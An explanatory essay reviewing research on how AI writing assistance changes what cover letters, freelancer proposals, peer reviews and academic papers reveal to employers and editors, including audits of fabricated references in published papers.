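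Access to ChatGPT raised the average grade by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the grades spread), although the group was small enough that this difference could be due to chance. Weak letters improved most, with a gain of 0.32 standard deviations at the tenth percentile and smaller gains towards the top.

Yet the recruiters were not clearly more willing to interview the students who had used ChatGPT. Their willingness depended mainly on two parts of the grade, the applicant's motivation and the letter's layout and clarity. ChatGPT mainly improved introductions and closings, even though about seven in ten of the students using it asked for help with the content of the motivation section. ChatGPT cut the rate of grammatical errors by 39% but also introduced longer words, and a standard score of reading ease fell by 12%. Abbas Nejad and colleagues think these two changes offset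 each other's effect on clarity.

Their explanation is plausible, but 137 students are too few to establish it. Motivation sections also scored 0.15 standard deviations higher with ChatGPT, which the experiment cannot reliably distinguish from the 0.28 increase for closings. The estimate for interviews is even less precise, with a margin of error running from a fall of about a quarter in the odds of a more favourable interview rating to more than a doubling of those odds. The experiment therefore did not find that ChatGPT helps applicants get interviews, but it did not rule out a large benefit.

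### What readers assume about AI

In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues asked 401 people who work in human resources to each grade five of twelve letters from the first experiment. One group was told nothing about AI. Another was told that some letters had been written with ChatGPT's help and had to guess which, and a third was told which ones. The second group guessed correctly 49% of the time, no better than chance.

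Recruiters who were told which letters had ChatGPT's help did not mark those letters down. But they graded the best letters that students had written alone 0.25 standard deviations higher than recruiters who had to guess. Abbas Nejad and colleagues conclude that recruiters reward good writing when they are certain that a person did it. However, the informed recruiters graded these letters only 0.09 standard deviations higher than recruiters who had heard nothing about AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Disclosure may therefore have only removed a suspicion that the researchers had raised by mentioning ChatGPT. There were also only four top letters, two written with ChatGPT's help and two without, so the result may partly depend on which letters the researchers picked.

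Outside experiments, readers rarely know whether AI wrote a message. Participants in Zhu and Molnar's email experiment did not suspect that AI was involved unless someone raised the possibility. Each read one email from a person called Alex, who was thanking a friend, applying to be a nanny, applying to be a data analyst or commenting on a colleague's project. ChatGPT had written all four emails. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence, and the researchers combined the ratings into one standardized score.

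Alex scored 0.39 when participants believed that he had written every word and −0.94 when they believed that AI had written the whole email. He scored 0.43 when nobody mentioned AI, and 0.13 when participants heard that the email might be entirely his or entirely AI's. Zhu and Molnar worked out how likely this last group must have thought AI was, supposing that they averaged the two known cases:

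0.13 = (1 − p) × 0.39 + p × (−0.94)

This gives a p of about 19%, and only 14% for the data analyst's cover letter. Yet the same participants estimated that about 32% of Americans used AI for messages every week. Part of the gap is reasonable, because most people who use AI for messages read the output before sending it. But a reader who assumes a 19% chance for every sender will overrate many of them once AI writing is common.

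Recruiters may be warier. Those in the second Tilburg experiment believed that 61% of applicants used AI, which could explain why a general warning about ChatGPT barely changed their grades. But their wariness did not help them identify the assisted letters, so they could only discount every letter a little, including those students had written alone.

### Longer reviews with nothing added

A text's appearance can mislead readers even when they are not mistaken about who wrote it. For *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, and padded them by hand. They repeated the headings as opening sentences, copied the summary into other sections and pasted in the paper's abstract. This increased the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding any new points.

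They then had 458 people from the conference rate one review each, in either its original or its padded form, on a seven-point scale. The original reviews averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29. A randomly chosen rating of a padded review would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of an original 64% of the time, counting ties as half. The evaluators were researchers in the field who had the paper in front of them but had not reviewed it themselves.

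Padding had its largest effect on coverage. Evaluators rated, on a five-point scale, whether the review covered everything it should, and padding raised that score by 0.83 points. It raised their scores for the reviewer's understanding of the paper by only 0.25. Evaluators seem to have relied on length instead of checking the review's contents against the paper. The effect was smaller among people who had supervised other reviewers at the conference than among ordinary reviewers (0.39 points against 0.58), but the difference could easily be chance.

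Evaluators have some reason to consider a review's length. Goldberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which accepted articles with longer reviews went on to collect more citations, so sincere reviewers who write more may well be more careful, an association that padding exploits. The ratings in this experiment had no consequences, and evaluators might read more closely if a prize or a reviewer's reputation depended on them. The padding was crude and took human effort, whereas a language model can lengthen a review in seconds and make the repetition much harder to spot.

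### Whether good writing certifies ability or reveals it

The largest experiment on writing help found no sign that it harmed employers. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) studied 480,948 people who signed up to an online freelance marketplace in June and July 2021. A random half got a writing tool that underlined errors in their profile, which serves as a résumé, and suggested corrections. Unlike ChatGPT, the tool could not write new passages. Among the about 195,000 people who completed a profile and were approved to apply for work, those with the tool were 8% more likely to find a job in their first month.

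Wiles and colleagues used the experiment to compare two accounts of why employers prefer well-written résumés. On the signalling view, good prose is evidence of an able or careful worker. A tool that gives everyone clean prose would lead employers to hire some weaker workers, who would disappoint them. On the clarity view, bad writing makes the facts in a résumé hard to see, so the tool would help employers recognize able people they used to pass over. Both views predict more hiring, so the test is how satisfied employers were afterwards.

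Employers were just as satisfied with workers who had the tool as with those who did not. Employers privately rate each worker on a ten-point scale at the end of a job. In an earlier draft of the paper (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023), the average rating was 8.84 for workers with the tool and 8.835 for those without it. Employers also gave workers with the tool at least as many hours and were just as likely to rehire them. Hourly wages were 10% higher in that group, apparently because employers hired a different mix of workers, and the higher pay should have made disappointment more likely.

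To explain this, Wiles and colleagues built a model in which some workers find it harder than others to write a good résumé, but this difficulty is unrelated to their productivity. Spence, by contrast, assumed that stronger workers find the signal easier to produce. In the model, a good résumé lets the employer see how productive its author is. When a tool makes such résumés easier to write, more workers reveal what they can do, and employers are no worse off. In the version published in *Management Science* in 2025, they take a more moderate position and describe writing as an imperfect signal of ability that also makes ability easier to see.

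The satisfaction ratings are weaker evidence for the clarity view than they look. If the tool raised hiring by 8%, only about 7% of the hires in that group were extra ones. Even if every extra worker scored a full point lower than the rest, the group's average would fall by only about 0.07, which is within the margin of error of ±0.10. The earlier draft estimated an 80% chance of detecting extra hires who were 0.2 standard deviations worse, which looks optimistic. The experiment does rule out widespread disappointment, and that alone is hard to reconcile with the idea that employers had been relying heavily on spelling to judge ability.

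The Tilburg economists point out how different the two settings were. Wiles and colleagues studied profiles of about 70 words, mostly about work experience, while the Dutch students wrote about 430 words, largely about their motivation and character. Errors made up 8.0% of the words in unassisted profiles but only 2.8% of those in the students' unassisted letters. In 2021, employers also had little reason to suspect that software had done the writing.

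Language may also explain some of the disagreement. Only about a fifth of the people on the marketplace came from English-speaking countries, and in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, the writers whose expertise became easier to judge were those from non-English-speaking countries. Poor English can hide a programmer's skill, so correcting it gives the employer new information. People who already write fluently have less hidden skill to uncover, and further polish is more likely to hide the differences between them. The kind of help also matters, because a tool that corrects a sentence leaves the worker's claim unchanged, while one that writes the sentence may add a claim the worker could not have made alone.

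### When everyone adapts

Because these researchers assigned AI or padding at random, they can attribute changes in evaluators' judgments to it. But they changed only some of the texts and left the rest of the market as it was. Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how many of the extra hires came at the expense of other applicants. If every applicant had the tool, it would give none of them an advantage over the others, though employers might still benefit from clearer profiles.

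Abbas Nejad and colleagues tried to estimate the wider effect with a model of a labour market in which the best companies hire the applicants who look best. Based on their first experiment, they assumed that AI closes 39% of the gap between a letter and the best possible one. On a ten-point scale, a letter scoring 4 then rises to about 6.3, and one scoring 8 rises to about 8.8. If everyone uses AI, a recruiter who sees a 6.3 can infer that the letter was originally a 4. If only some applicants use it, the letter could be an assisted 4 or an unassisted 6.3, and the recruiter will sometimes match applicants to the wrong jobs.

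In their calculations, these mismatches reduce the total value of the jobs by about 0.4% when half of applicants use AI. The loss peaks at 0.8% when about 80% use it and disappears when everyone does. That last result depends on AI giving the same boost to any two letters of equal quality. In the model of Cowgill and colleagues, the boost varies from writer to writer, so even if everyone used AI, recruiters could not subtract it exactly and recover the lost information.

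Both models also assume that employers keep reading letters. An employer who no longer trusts letters can stop using them and interview more people, and applicants will then shift their effort and their use of AI to preparing for interviews. Experiments with a fixed set of letters can't capture that shift, so economists have also studied evidence from whole markets, as in *Signaling in the Age of AI*.

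## Hiring records from before and after AI-written applications

Freelancer.com is an online marketplace where employers post short jobs, such as building a website, and freelancers around the world compete for them. Each applicant names a price, called a bid, and writes a short proposal that serves as a cover letter. The platform ranks applicants mainly by a reputation score based on their past jobs and reviews, and the employer hires one of them or nobody. In April 2023 the company launched a tool that writes the proposal in one click. Employers can't see who has used it. Two teams of economists have studied the company's records to find out what happened to the value of a good proposal.

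### What a tailored proposal was worth

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. To measure how well proposals were tailored to the job, they had a language model score them 0, 1 or 2 on nine criteria. Five criteria, which counted double, were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant understood the job's goal or suggested a plan for it. The other four were relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. They set the tailoring scores to zero for any proposal that was almost identical to another by the same freelancer, and put the total on a scale from 0 to 18. In a small test, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' differed from each other.

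They measured effort as the time between a freelancer's first click on the job post and her application. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, that time averaged about a minute and a half. Even so, the same freelancer wrote better-tailored proposals when she took longer.

Galdin and Silbert then calculated how much an applicant would have to cut her bid to improve her chances as much as a more tailored proposal would. Before ChatGPT, increasing tailoring by one standard deviation was worth a bid cut of about $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250.

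| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for proposals (0–18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Value of one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of one standard deviation more reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point of tailoring | +1.7 percentage points | 0.0 percentage points |

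Proposals varied more in 2024 than before ChatGPT, but employers could learn less from them. Cowgill and colleagues' model allows for both when the boost from AI has little to do with expertise. Proposals written with the platform's tool averaged 11.9 points. Among these, the link between effort and score reversed, and freelancers who took longer got lower scores.

The last row of the table concerns freelancers who got the job. Before ChatGPT, a freelancer whose proposal scored one standard deviation higher was about 5 percentage points more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. In 2024 the best estimate was zero, and the margin of error allowed for an advantage of about 2 points at most. But the time a freelancer spent on the application still predicted success almost as well as before. Careful applicants apparently still did better work, but employers could no longer recognize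 them by their proposals.

These comparisons leave out everyone who was not hired. A freelancer who won a job despite a poor proposal may have had some other merit, which would make proposals look less informative than they were. That problem existed in both periods, so it doesn't easily explain the change. Employers in 2024 still valued tailoring more than half as much as before. Some of them may have been slow to notice that it no longer predicted good work.

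The scores also help explain why Wiles and colleagues found no harm to employers from a tool that corrected freelancers' spelling and grammar. Galdin and Silbert split their measure and found that, before ChatGPT, one standard deviation more on the five tailoring criteria was worth $26.92, compared with $6.58 for the other four. Employers on Freelancer.com cared much more about whether an applicant had engaged with their job than about whether she wrote well, and correcting her English would not have changed the more valuable signal.

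### How the model estimates ability

The records show whom employers hired, but not how able each applicant was. Other things also changed after ChatGPT's release, including the average number of applications per job, which rose from 29 to 63. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the pre-ChatGPT market and used it to estimate what would happen if proposals stopped carrying information and nothing else changed.

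In the model, each freelancer knows her ability and the lowest payment she would accept for the job. She chooses a bid and decides how long to spend on the proposal. More effort tends to produce a better-tailored proposal, though chance also affects the result. The employer sees the bids, the proposals and facts such as reputation and country, and hires whoever seems to offer the best value, or no one. As in Spence's model, effort is easier for more able freelancers.

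The researchers worked backwards from what freelancers did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a freelancer who bids $140 has a 4% chance of getting the job, and that each extra dollar on her bid would lower this by 0.05 percentage points. If $140 is her best bid, she must stand to gain $80 from being hired, because only then does the extra dollar she might earn exactly balance the chance she would lose:

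4% × $1 = 0.05% × $80

So her lowest acceptable payment is $60. Now suppose she stops writing when another minute would raise her chance of being hired by half a percentage point. That minute would be worth 0.5% × $80, or 40 cents, so the effort must cost her about that much. Another freelancer who keeps writing until a further minute is worth only 20 cents must find the work easier, so the model gives her a higher ability.

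The model assumes, without testing, that freelancers with higher ability find it easier to write a tailored proposal, so "ability" here means whatever makes that easier. One check supports the estimates, because hired freelancers with higher estimated ability were more likely to finish with a five-star rating.

On this measure, employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in ability at $52. Ability had a correlation of 0.55 with the tailoring score, so the score accounted for about 30% of the variation in ability. More able freelancers also tended to want more money, though the correlation was only 0.19.

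### What happened when the model removed the signal

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which writing takes no effort. Every freelancer can send a perfectly tailored proposal, so employers ignore proposals and choose by price, reputation and other facts they can see. Compared with the simulated market before ChatGPT, employers hired freelancers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The average winning bid fell by 5%, from $108 to $103.

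Able freelancers who wanted high pay did worst. For those in the top fifth on both ability and lowest acceptable payment, the chance of being hired fell by 24%. They could no longer show why they were worth the extra money. Freelancers who were just as expensive but in the bottom fifth for ability became 39% more likely to be hired, although employers still rarely hired them.

Employers ended up less than 1% better off, because lower prices made up for the weaker freelancers they hired. Freelancers lost 4% overall, even though they no longer spent any effort on proposals. Freelancers bear most of the loss on a crowded platform where they compete on price.

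All these figures are simulated effects of removing the signal completely. Galdin and Silbert did not observe employers hiring 19% fewer able freelancers after ChatGPT. They did not estimate ability for that period, because their method relies on effort and tailoring going together, and by then the two no longer did.

Winning bids in the actual records fell by 4.6%, from an average of $113 to $108, which is very close to the simulated change. But with twice as many applicants per job, bids would probably have fallen anyway, so the match may be a coincidence.

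### The first months of the AI tool

The other study of the platform, *Signaling in the Age of AI*, by Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye, focuses on the launch of the writing tool. In a version from November 2026, they analyse 5.8 million bids on 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. The tool became available on a single day, 19 April, but only to freelancers with a membership costing at least $8.95 a month. These members sent most of the bids. After the launch, freelancers used the tool for about one bid in six.

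Cui, Dias and Ye measured tailoring by the words a proposal shared with the job post, giving more weight to unusual words. To estimate the tool's effect on proposals, they compared freelancers who had access with those who didn't, before and after the launch. OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks earlier, so they had to assume its effects had settled by the launch. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations. Access helped freelancers with generic earlier proposals the most, which narrowed the gap between careful and careless applicants.

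Employers on the platform often open a private chat with promising applicants, which the researchers call a callback. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link with callbacks weakened by 70% among proposals written with the tool and by 36% among the rest. Employers may have recognized some of the AI's work, but they also gave less credit for tailoring to freelancers who had not used the tool. Some of those freelancers may have used ChatGPT instead, which the records would not show.

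The link fell by 51% among employers who had hired someone on the platform before the launch and by 28.5% among those who had not. Cui, Dias and Ye suggest that experienced employers were more aware of the change because they knew what applications used to look like. But experienced employers had also given tailoring more weight before the launch, and afterwards the two groups gave it almost exactly the same weight. So experienced employers may have lost an advantage in reading proposals rather than become more sceptical than beginners.

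Meanwhile, the link between reputation and callbacks grew by 22%. Reputation did not become a clearly better predictor of offers, so employers seem to have relied on it more when deciding whom to talk to than when deciding whom to hire.

All employers were exposed to the tool from the same day, so the researchers could only compare the months before and after its launch. Other changes in 2023 may have contributed to the fall, but it began in the first month after the launch and persisted.

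Despite these changes, the share of jobs that led to a callback, a hire or a completed project stayed about the same, as did average bids and the prices employers paid. Freelancers with access to the tool may have received about 5% more callbacks, but that estimate depends heavily on assuming that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

Freelancers sent more than three-quarters of the proposals written with the tool within a minute of clicking on it. When the same freelancer spent about three minutes longer editing, her chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 0.44%. She may simply have spent longer on jobs that suited her. Galdin and Silbert also found that spending more time on AI-written proposals was associated with lower tailoring scores, so if the editing itself helped, it probably did so in ways their score doesn't measure.

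### Why the results look so different

In both studies, tailored proposals lost much of their value. The studies seem to differ on whether this mattered, since one describes a less meritocratic market with lower pay and the other finds hiring and prices unchanged.

Some of that disagreement is only apparent. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the share of jobs that led to a hire fell only from 40.9% to 40.2%, a change that would be hard to see in a graph of weekly hiring. Their main result is about who gets hired. Cui, Dias and Ye did not estimate the ability of the people hired, and a market can fill the same number of jobs with weaker freelancers. Their finding on completed projects is some evidence against a large decline in quality, although mediocre work can also count as completed.

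Prices are a more direct comparison, because a 5% fall should be visible. But it matters whether the signal is lost partly or completely. In the months after the launch, freelancers wrote most proposals without the tool, and about half of the link between tailoring and callbacks survived. Employers could also rely on reputation or question applicants in a private chat. The simulation lets employers use reputation but not change how they interview.

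The studies also start from different points. Cui, Dias and Ye's "before" period runs from January to April 2023, when ChatGPT was already available. Galdin and Silbert found that the link between tailoring and hiring began to weaken soon after ChatGPT's release, so the 52% fall probably started from an already reduced level. From before ChatGPT's release to 2024, the weight employers gave each point of tailoring fell by almost two-thirds.

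The measures of tailoring also differ. One is based on the words a proposal shares with the job post, so copying phrases raises the score. Galdin and Silbert used a language model and told it to give no credit for copying. Both measures predicted hiring before the tool was introduced and did so much less well afterwards, so the main finding does not depend on how the researchers scored the text.

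Five months was also a short time for freelancers and employers to adapt. Able freelancers who lose work to cheaper competitors might take a year to lower their prices or leave the platform. The simulated figures are best read as an estimate of where this market would end up if proposals became worthless as a signal and employers found nothing new to replace them. The observed figures come from a market where proposals had lost only part of their value as a signal and employers still had other signals to use.

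### What the move to reputation does to newcomers

A freelancer who hasn't completed a job has no reviews to show clients. In Cui, Dias and Ye's data, about one bid in 170 led to an offer before the tool's launch. At that rate, someone on the free plan, which allows six bids a month, would wait more than two years for an offer, and a newcomer's chances are probably worse than average. The proposal was one of the few things a newcomer could improve straight away.

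In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, removing the signal lowered newcomers' chance of being hired by 6.7% and raised the chance for freelancers with high reputations by 2.2%. These changes are small next to the 19% loss for the most able fifth, because ability varies mostly among people who look alike on paper. Reputation, country and how soon a freelancer responded to the job post together explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, so they give an employer almost no help in picking the best of ten newcomers.

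The 3% applies only to the kind of ability that freelancers showed through their proposals. Reputation still predicted five-star work in 2024, and it may capture other qualities, such as reliability. Employers who turned to reputation were learning something different from what they had learned from proposals.

In all 14 groups that Galdin and Silbert formed by region and response time, newcomers also had higher average estimated ability than freelancers with high reputations. Galdin and Silbert inferred ability from effort, so this may partly reflect how hard newcomers were trying. Even so, employers who choose mainly by reputation are likely to pass over some of the people who would do the job most carefully.

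A short paid trial would give newcomers another way to prove themselves. Galdin and Silbert suggest contracts that let employers learn about people on the job. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models supervised work trials as a kind of evidence that AI is less able to replace. Both approaches would take employers more time than reading a 90-word proposal.

### Ordinary employers

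Most employers have no reputation score to use. The 2026 evidence about them agrees with the Freelancer.com studies but is much weaker. *The cover letter is obsolete in job applications* (Kragh, 2026) describes interviews that Karen Modesta Olsen, a professor at the Norwegian business school NHH, and two former students conducted with recruiters in large organizations and recruitment agencies. The recruiters said they now give cover letters very little weight and rely more on job interviews. In the trade press, *The cover letter is dead. Here’s how to get hired without one* (Howard, 2026) reports that a growing number of companies have stopped asking for letters and that recruiters increasingly ignore the ones they still receive. These accounts describe what recruiters say they do, and they don't show whether companies now hire better or worse people.

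Judd Kessler, an economist at the Wharton School, told Fortune (2026) that employers in Cui, Dias and Ye's research stopped relying on letters in their hiring decisions. That fairly describes job offers, but employers on Freelancer.com still used proposals to decide whom to contact, giving them about half as much weight as before.

Employers may be relying less on online applications as a whole. According to figures from the job site Glassdoor, reported by StaffingHub, these applications led to 76% of interviews in 2023 but only 66% in 2025, and their share of job offers fell from 73% to 60%. One possible reason is that polished applications are hard to tell apart. Another is that employers have too many to read, since the number of applications has tripled since 2017. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the figures.

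More employers are also using AI to screen résumés and applications. In a survey of 1,500 US hiring managers for Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Trends Report* (2026), 58% said they did so, up from 35% a year earlier. Resume Genius sells résumé help, so its survey deserves some caution. If the trend is real, the Freelancer.com results may be a poor guide to how much a tailored letter matters now, because they come from a time when people probably did most of the reading.

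The move to work history is likely to be hardest on people applying for their first job. Abbas Nejad and colleagues point out that employers have few signals for entry-level positions because applicants have so little experience. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, found that after ChatGPT came out, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over ten quarters in the industries and states most exposed to AI, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Employers may need fewer junior staff when AI can do some of their work, so this fall can't be blamed on cover letters.

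## Journal and conference records: submissions, references and reviews

Journals and conferences record an expert's verdict on nearly every paper they receive, while employers seldom find out how good their rejected applicants were. Researchers can use the journal and conference records to test whether well-presented papers are still better than others.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. The preprints appeared between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). To detect AI writing, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then checked whether the words in later abstracts were closer to those in the originals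 or the rewrites.

They counted an author as an AI user from her first flagged paper onwards and compared her output with that of similar authors who had no flagged papers. AI users' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The increase was 43–89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, who probably found writing in English harder than most. AI may not have caused all of the increase, because an author had to post a paper to be counted as an AI user, and someone in a productive spell is more likely to do so.

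### When complex prose became a bad sign

Kusumegi and colleagues measured how complex the writing was with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which depends on only two things:

score = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A low score means long sentences and long words. As a rough measure of quality, the researchers checked whether each preprint posted since 2023 had come out in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published if they showed no sign of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The researchers found the same reversal when they measured promotional language instead.

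Publication takes time and depends partly on luck, so the researchers repeated the test with reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference. Complex prose was again associated with higher scores for papers written without AI and lower scores for AI-assisted ones.

If everyone could produce complex prose equally easily, its likelihood ratio should fall to 1. Among AI-assisted papers it fell below 1, so easier writing alone would not explain the reversal. Perhaps the most complex papers in this group came from researchers who left the most text to AI, edited it least, and were just as careless with the research. Kusumegi and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

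All these papers predate reasoning models and AI systems that can do parts of the research. Current models can also write plainly when asked. The reversal may have weakened or grown since 2024, so editors shouldn't treat complex prose as a reliable warning sign today.

### Submissions to one journal

Four editors of the management journal *Organization Science* have published more recent figures in *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). They analysed 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. The journal received 42% more submissions in 2024 and 2025 than in the previous two years. Papers with little or no AI writing became less common, so AI-assisted papers account for the growth.

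Submissions to machine learning conferences have grown even faster. NeurIPS received 75% more submissions in 2025 than in 2023, according to Gartenberg and colleagues. ICLR received 7,243 submissions for 2024 and, according to *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026), about 20,000 for 2026. The field was expanding anyway, so AI writing can't explain all of the growth.

Authors also need a reason to submit more papers. Gartenberg and colleagues compared two groups of 48 business schools. The first group had published more in top journals after a ranking began counting such papers in 2005, and the second had not. After ChatGPT came out, the first group submitted about one more paper per school per year, and the increase consisted of AI-assisted papers. A school's response to the ranking is an indirect measure of pressure to publish, but the result suggests that AI increased submissions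 most where universities reward the number of papers.

The editors used a commercial detector to estimate how much of each abstract AI had written. Such tools can be wrong about a single paper, so the editors report only totals. Editors reject many papers without sending them to reviewers, which is called desk rejection.

| AI writing in the abstract | 0–15% | 15–30% | 30–70% | Over 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
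| Submissions since ChatGPT's release | 2,754 | 771 | 717 | 473 |
| Desk rejections | 43.7% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 69.6% |
| Invitations to revise and resubmit | 11.9% | 13.1% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| Average reading ease, in standard deviations | 0.04 | −0.33 | −0.61 | −1.27 |

Of the papers that editors sent to reviewers, 5.8% had heavily AI-written abstracts, compared with 14.7% of those they rejected without review, a likelihood ratio of 0.4. For abstracts with 15–30% AI writing, the ratio was 1.4, so some AI help was not a bad sign and may have been a slightly good one.

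The invitation rates understate how well the heavily AI-written papers did. Nearly a third of those that went to reviewers had been neither rejected nor invited to revise by the end of the study, presumably because many were recent. Among papers with a decision, editors invited revisions for 15% of the heavily AI-written ones and 23% of those with the least AI. Most of the difference between the groups arises at the desk stage, when an editor alone decides whether to send a paper to reviewers.

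### One score, two meanings

Average reading ease at *Organization Science* fell by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026. Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that the writing got worse. Kusumegi and colleagues invert the same score to measure complexity, which used to correlate with scientific merit.

The formula can't show which interpretation is right. An abstract averaging 25 words per sentence scores 29 if its words average 1.8 syllables and 12 if they average 2.0. An author could lower the score by using a precise technical term or by writing "operationalization" where "measure" would do. Shuffling the words within each sentence would not change the score.

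Nearly all the reviewers of *More Versus Better* asked whether it measured writing quality. Gartenberg and colleagues answered that all the traditional measures had declined. But several of those measures are also calculated from sentence length and long words, so their agreement adds little evidence. AI-written abstracts also had more jargon and more verbs turned into nouns, which is better evidence. They had fewer passives, fewer hedges and more specifics, however, so the prose was harder to read but not worse in every way.

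Despite their different labels, both studies find that AI-assisted papers are harder to read and that the hardest to read do worst. At *Organization Science*, heavily AI-written papers averaged −1.27 on reading ease overall, while those that passed screening averaged −1.09.

The studies disagree about papers written without much AI. On the preprint archives, papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published, while at *Organization Science* the papers that passed screening were slightly easier to read than average (0.10 against 0.04). Publication anywhere is a different test from one selective journal's screening, and management editors may value plain prose more than physicists do. Reading ease was never much help to the journal's editors anyway, since an improvement of one standard deviation lowered the chance of desk rejection by less than three percentage points.

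### Whether editors reject the style or the research

Both studies measure quality by editors' and reviewers' decisions. If they simply dislike prose that sounds like AI, the figures would reflect that prejudice rather than a large number of weak papers.

Reading difficulty explains little of the gap in desk rejections. Heavily AI-written abstracts were 1.3 standard deviations harder to read, by Flesch score, than those with the least AI text. That difference would account for less than 4 of the 26 percentage points between their desk-rejection rates. But editors could also recognize AI prose by habits that the Flesch score doesn't measure, such as stock phrases.

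Comparing papers by the same author is more revealing. If editors were penalizing a style, an author's AI-written papers should do worse than her other papers. Gartenberg and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind, which suggests that heavy AI use is common among authors whose papers editors would have rejected anyway. But the test can use only authors who submitted more than once, and editors may have been judging some authors by their names. Reading ease still mattered in the same comparison, so editors seem to mark down prose that is hard to read, whether a person or AI wrote it.

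Teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries had a desk rejection rate about 32 percentage points higher than other teams, and AI use did not reduce the gap. But in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, ChatGPT made it easier to recognize expertise in writers from non-English-speaking countries. An expert's short pitch may need only better English, while a paper also has to suit the journal's theories and methods.

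The style explanation is also less likely for the earlier data, because the ICLR reviewers read their papers in late 2023, when few people had much practice at spotting AI prose. Gartenberg and colleagues think it unlikely that their own editors recognized it, but they don't report asking them. It is getting harder to assume that editors won't notice. *The New Atlantis*, a journal of essays on science and technology, now presumes that submissions that sound like AI are machine-written, according to Entangled Text's *The New Atlantis bans all AI-written text* (2026). Once editors do this, we can no longer tell from their rejections whether AI-assisted work is weaker.

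Neither team gave editors the same research written in two styles, which would be the most direct test. On the evidence so far, dislike of AI style probably explains only a small part of the rejections before 2026. The records can't show how much weaker the research itself was.

### References to works that do not exist

Fabricated references can be identified without relying on an editor's taste. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues checked 97.1 million references in 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers published since January 2023. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

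These references looked plausible because they fitted the paper's topic, followed the right format and often named real researchers. One 2025 paper on urinary surgery had 18 of them among 30 checked references, but 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers remained uncorrected.

Rates are higher in computing. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. It found fabricated references in 295 of 17,842 papers, and the share rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, according to figures in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). *Testing Our Foundations* (Arnold, Camp and colleagues, 2026) checked computing education research by hand and found far fewer, with 30 fabricated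 references in 14 papers. But the number at the field's main conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

In the broadest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched scholarly databases and Google Scholar for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real works never turn up in such searches, so they took the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers. Projected over all of 2025, that comes to about 147,000 fabricated references.

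The two largest audits disagree widely on the number of fabricated references. For PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years. Per paper, the estimates differ by a factor of more than twenty. Topaz's team started from the identifier attached to each reference, such as a PubMed number, and probably missed many fabricated references that had none. Zhao and colleagues could be counting some real works that databases have been slow to add, although they consider their estimate conservative. Every audit found a rise, so the rise is well established, but nobody knows precisely how common fabricated references are.

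Editors and reviewers catch few of these references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references through to publication and estimated that 85% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. On arXiv, where moderators screen submissions but don't audit references, about 79% got through. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial by the editors of one of its education journals after they could not explain its fake references.

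### What a reference list used to show

A list of obscure but relevant works used to be some evidence of knowledge, because an author had to know the literature or search it to compile one. The evidence was never strong, since authors could copy references from other papers, but even a quick search usually meant seeing a title and an abstract. Now an author can ask an AI system for ten references on a point and paste them in without opening them.

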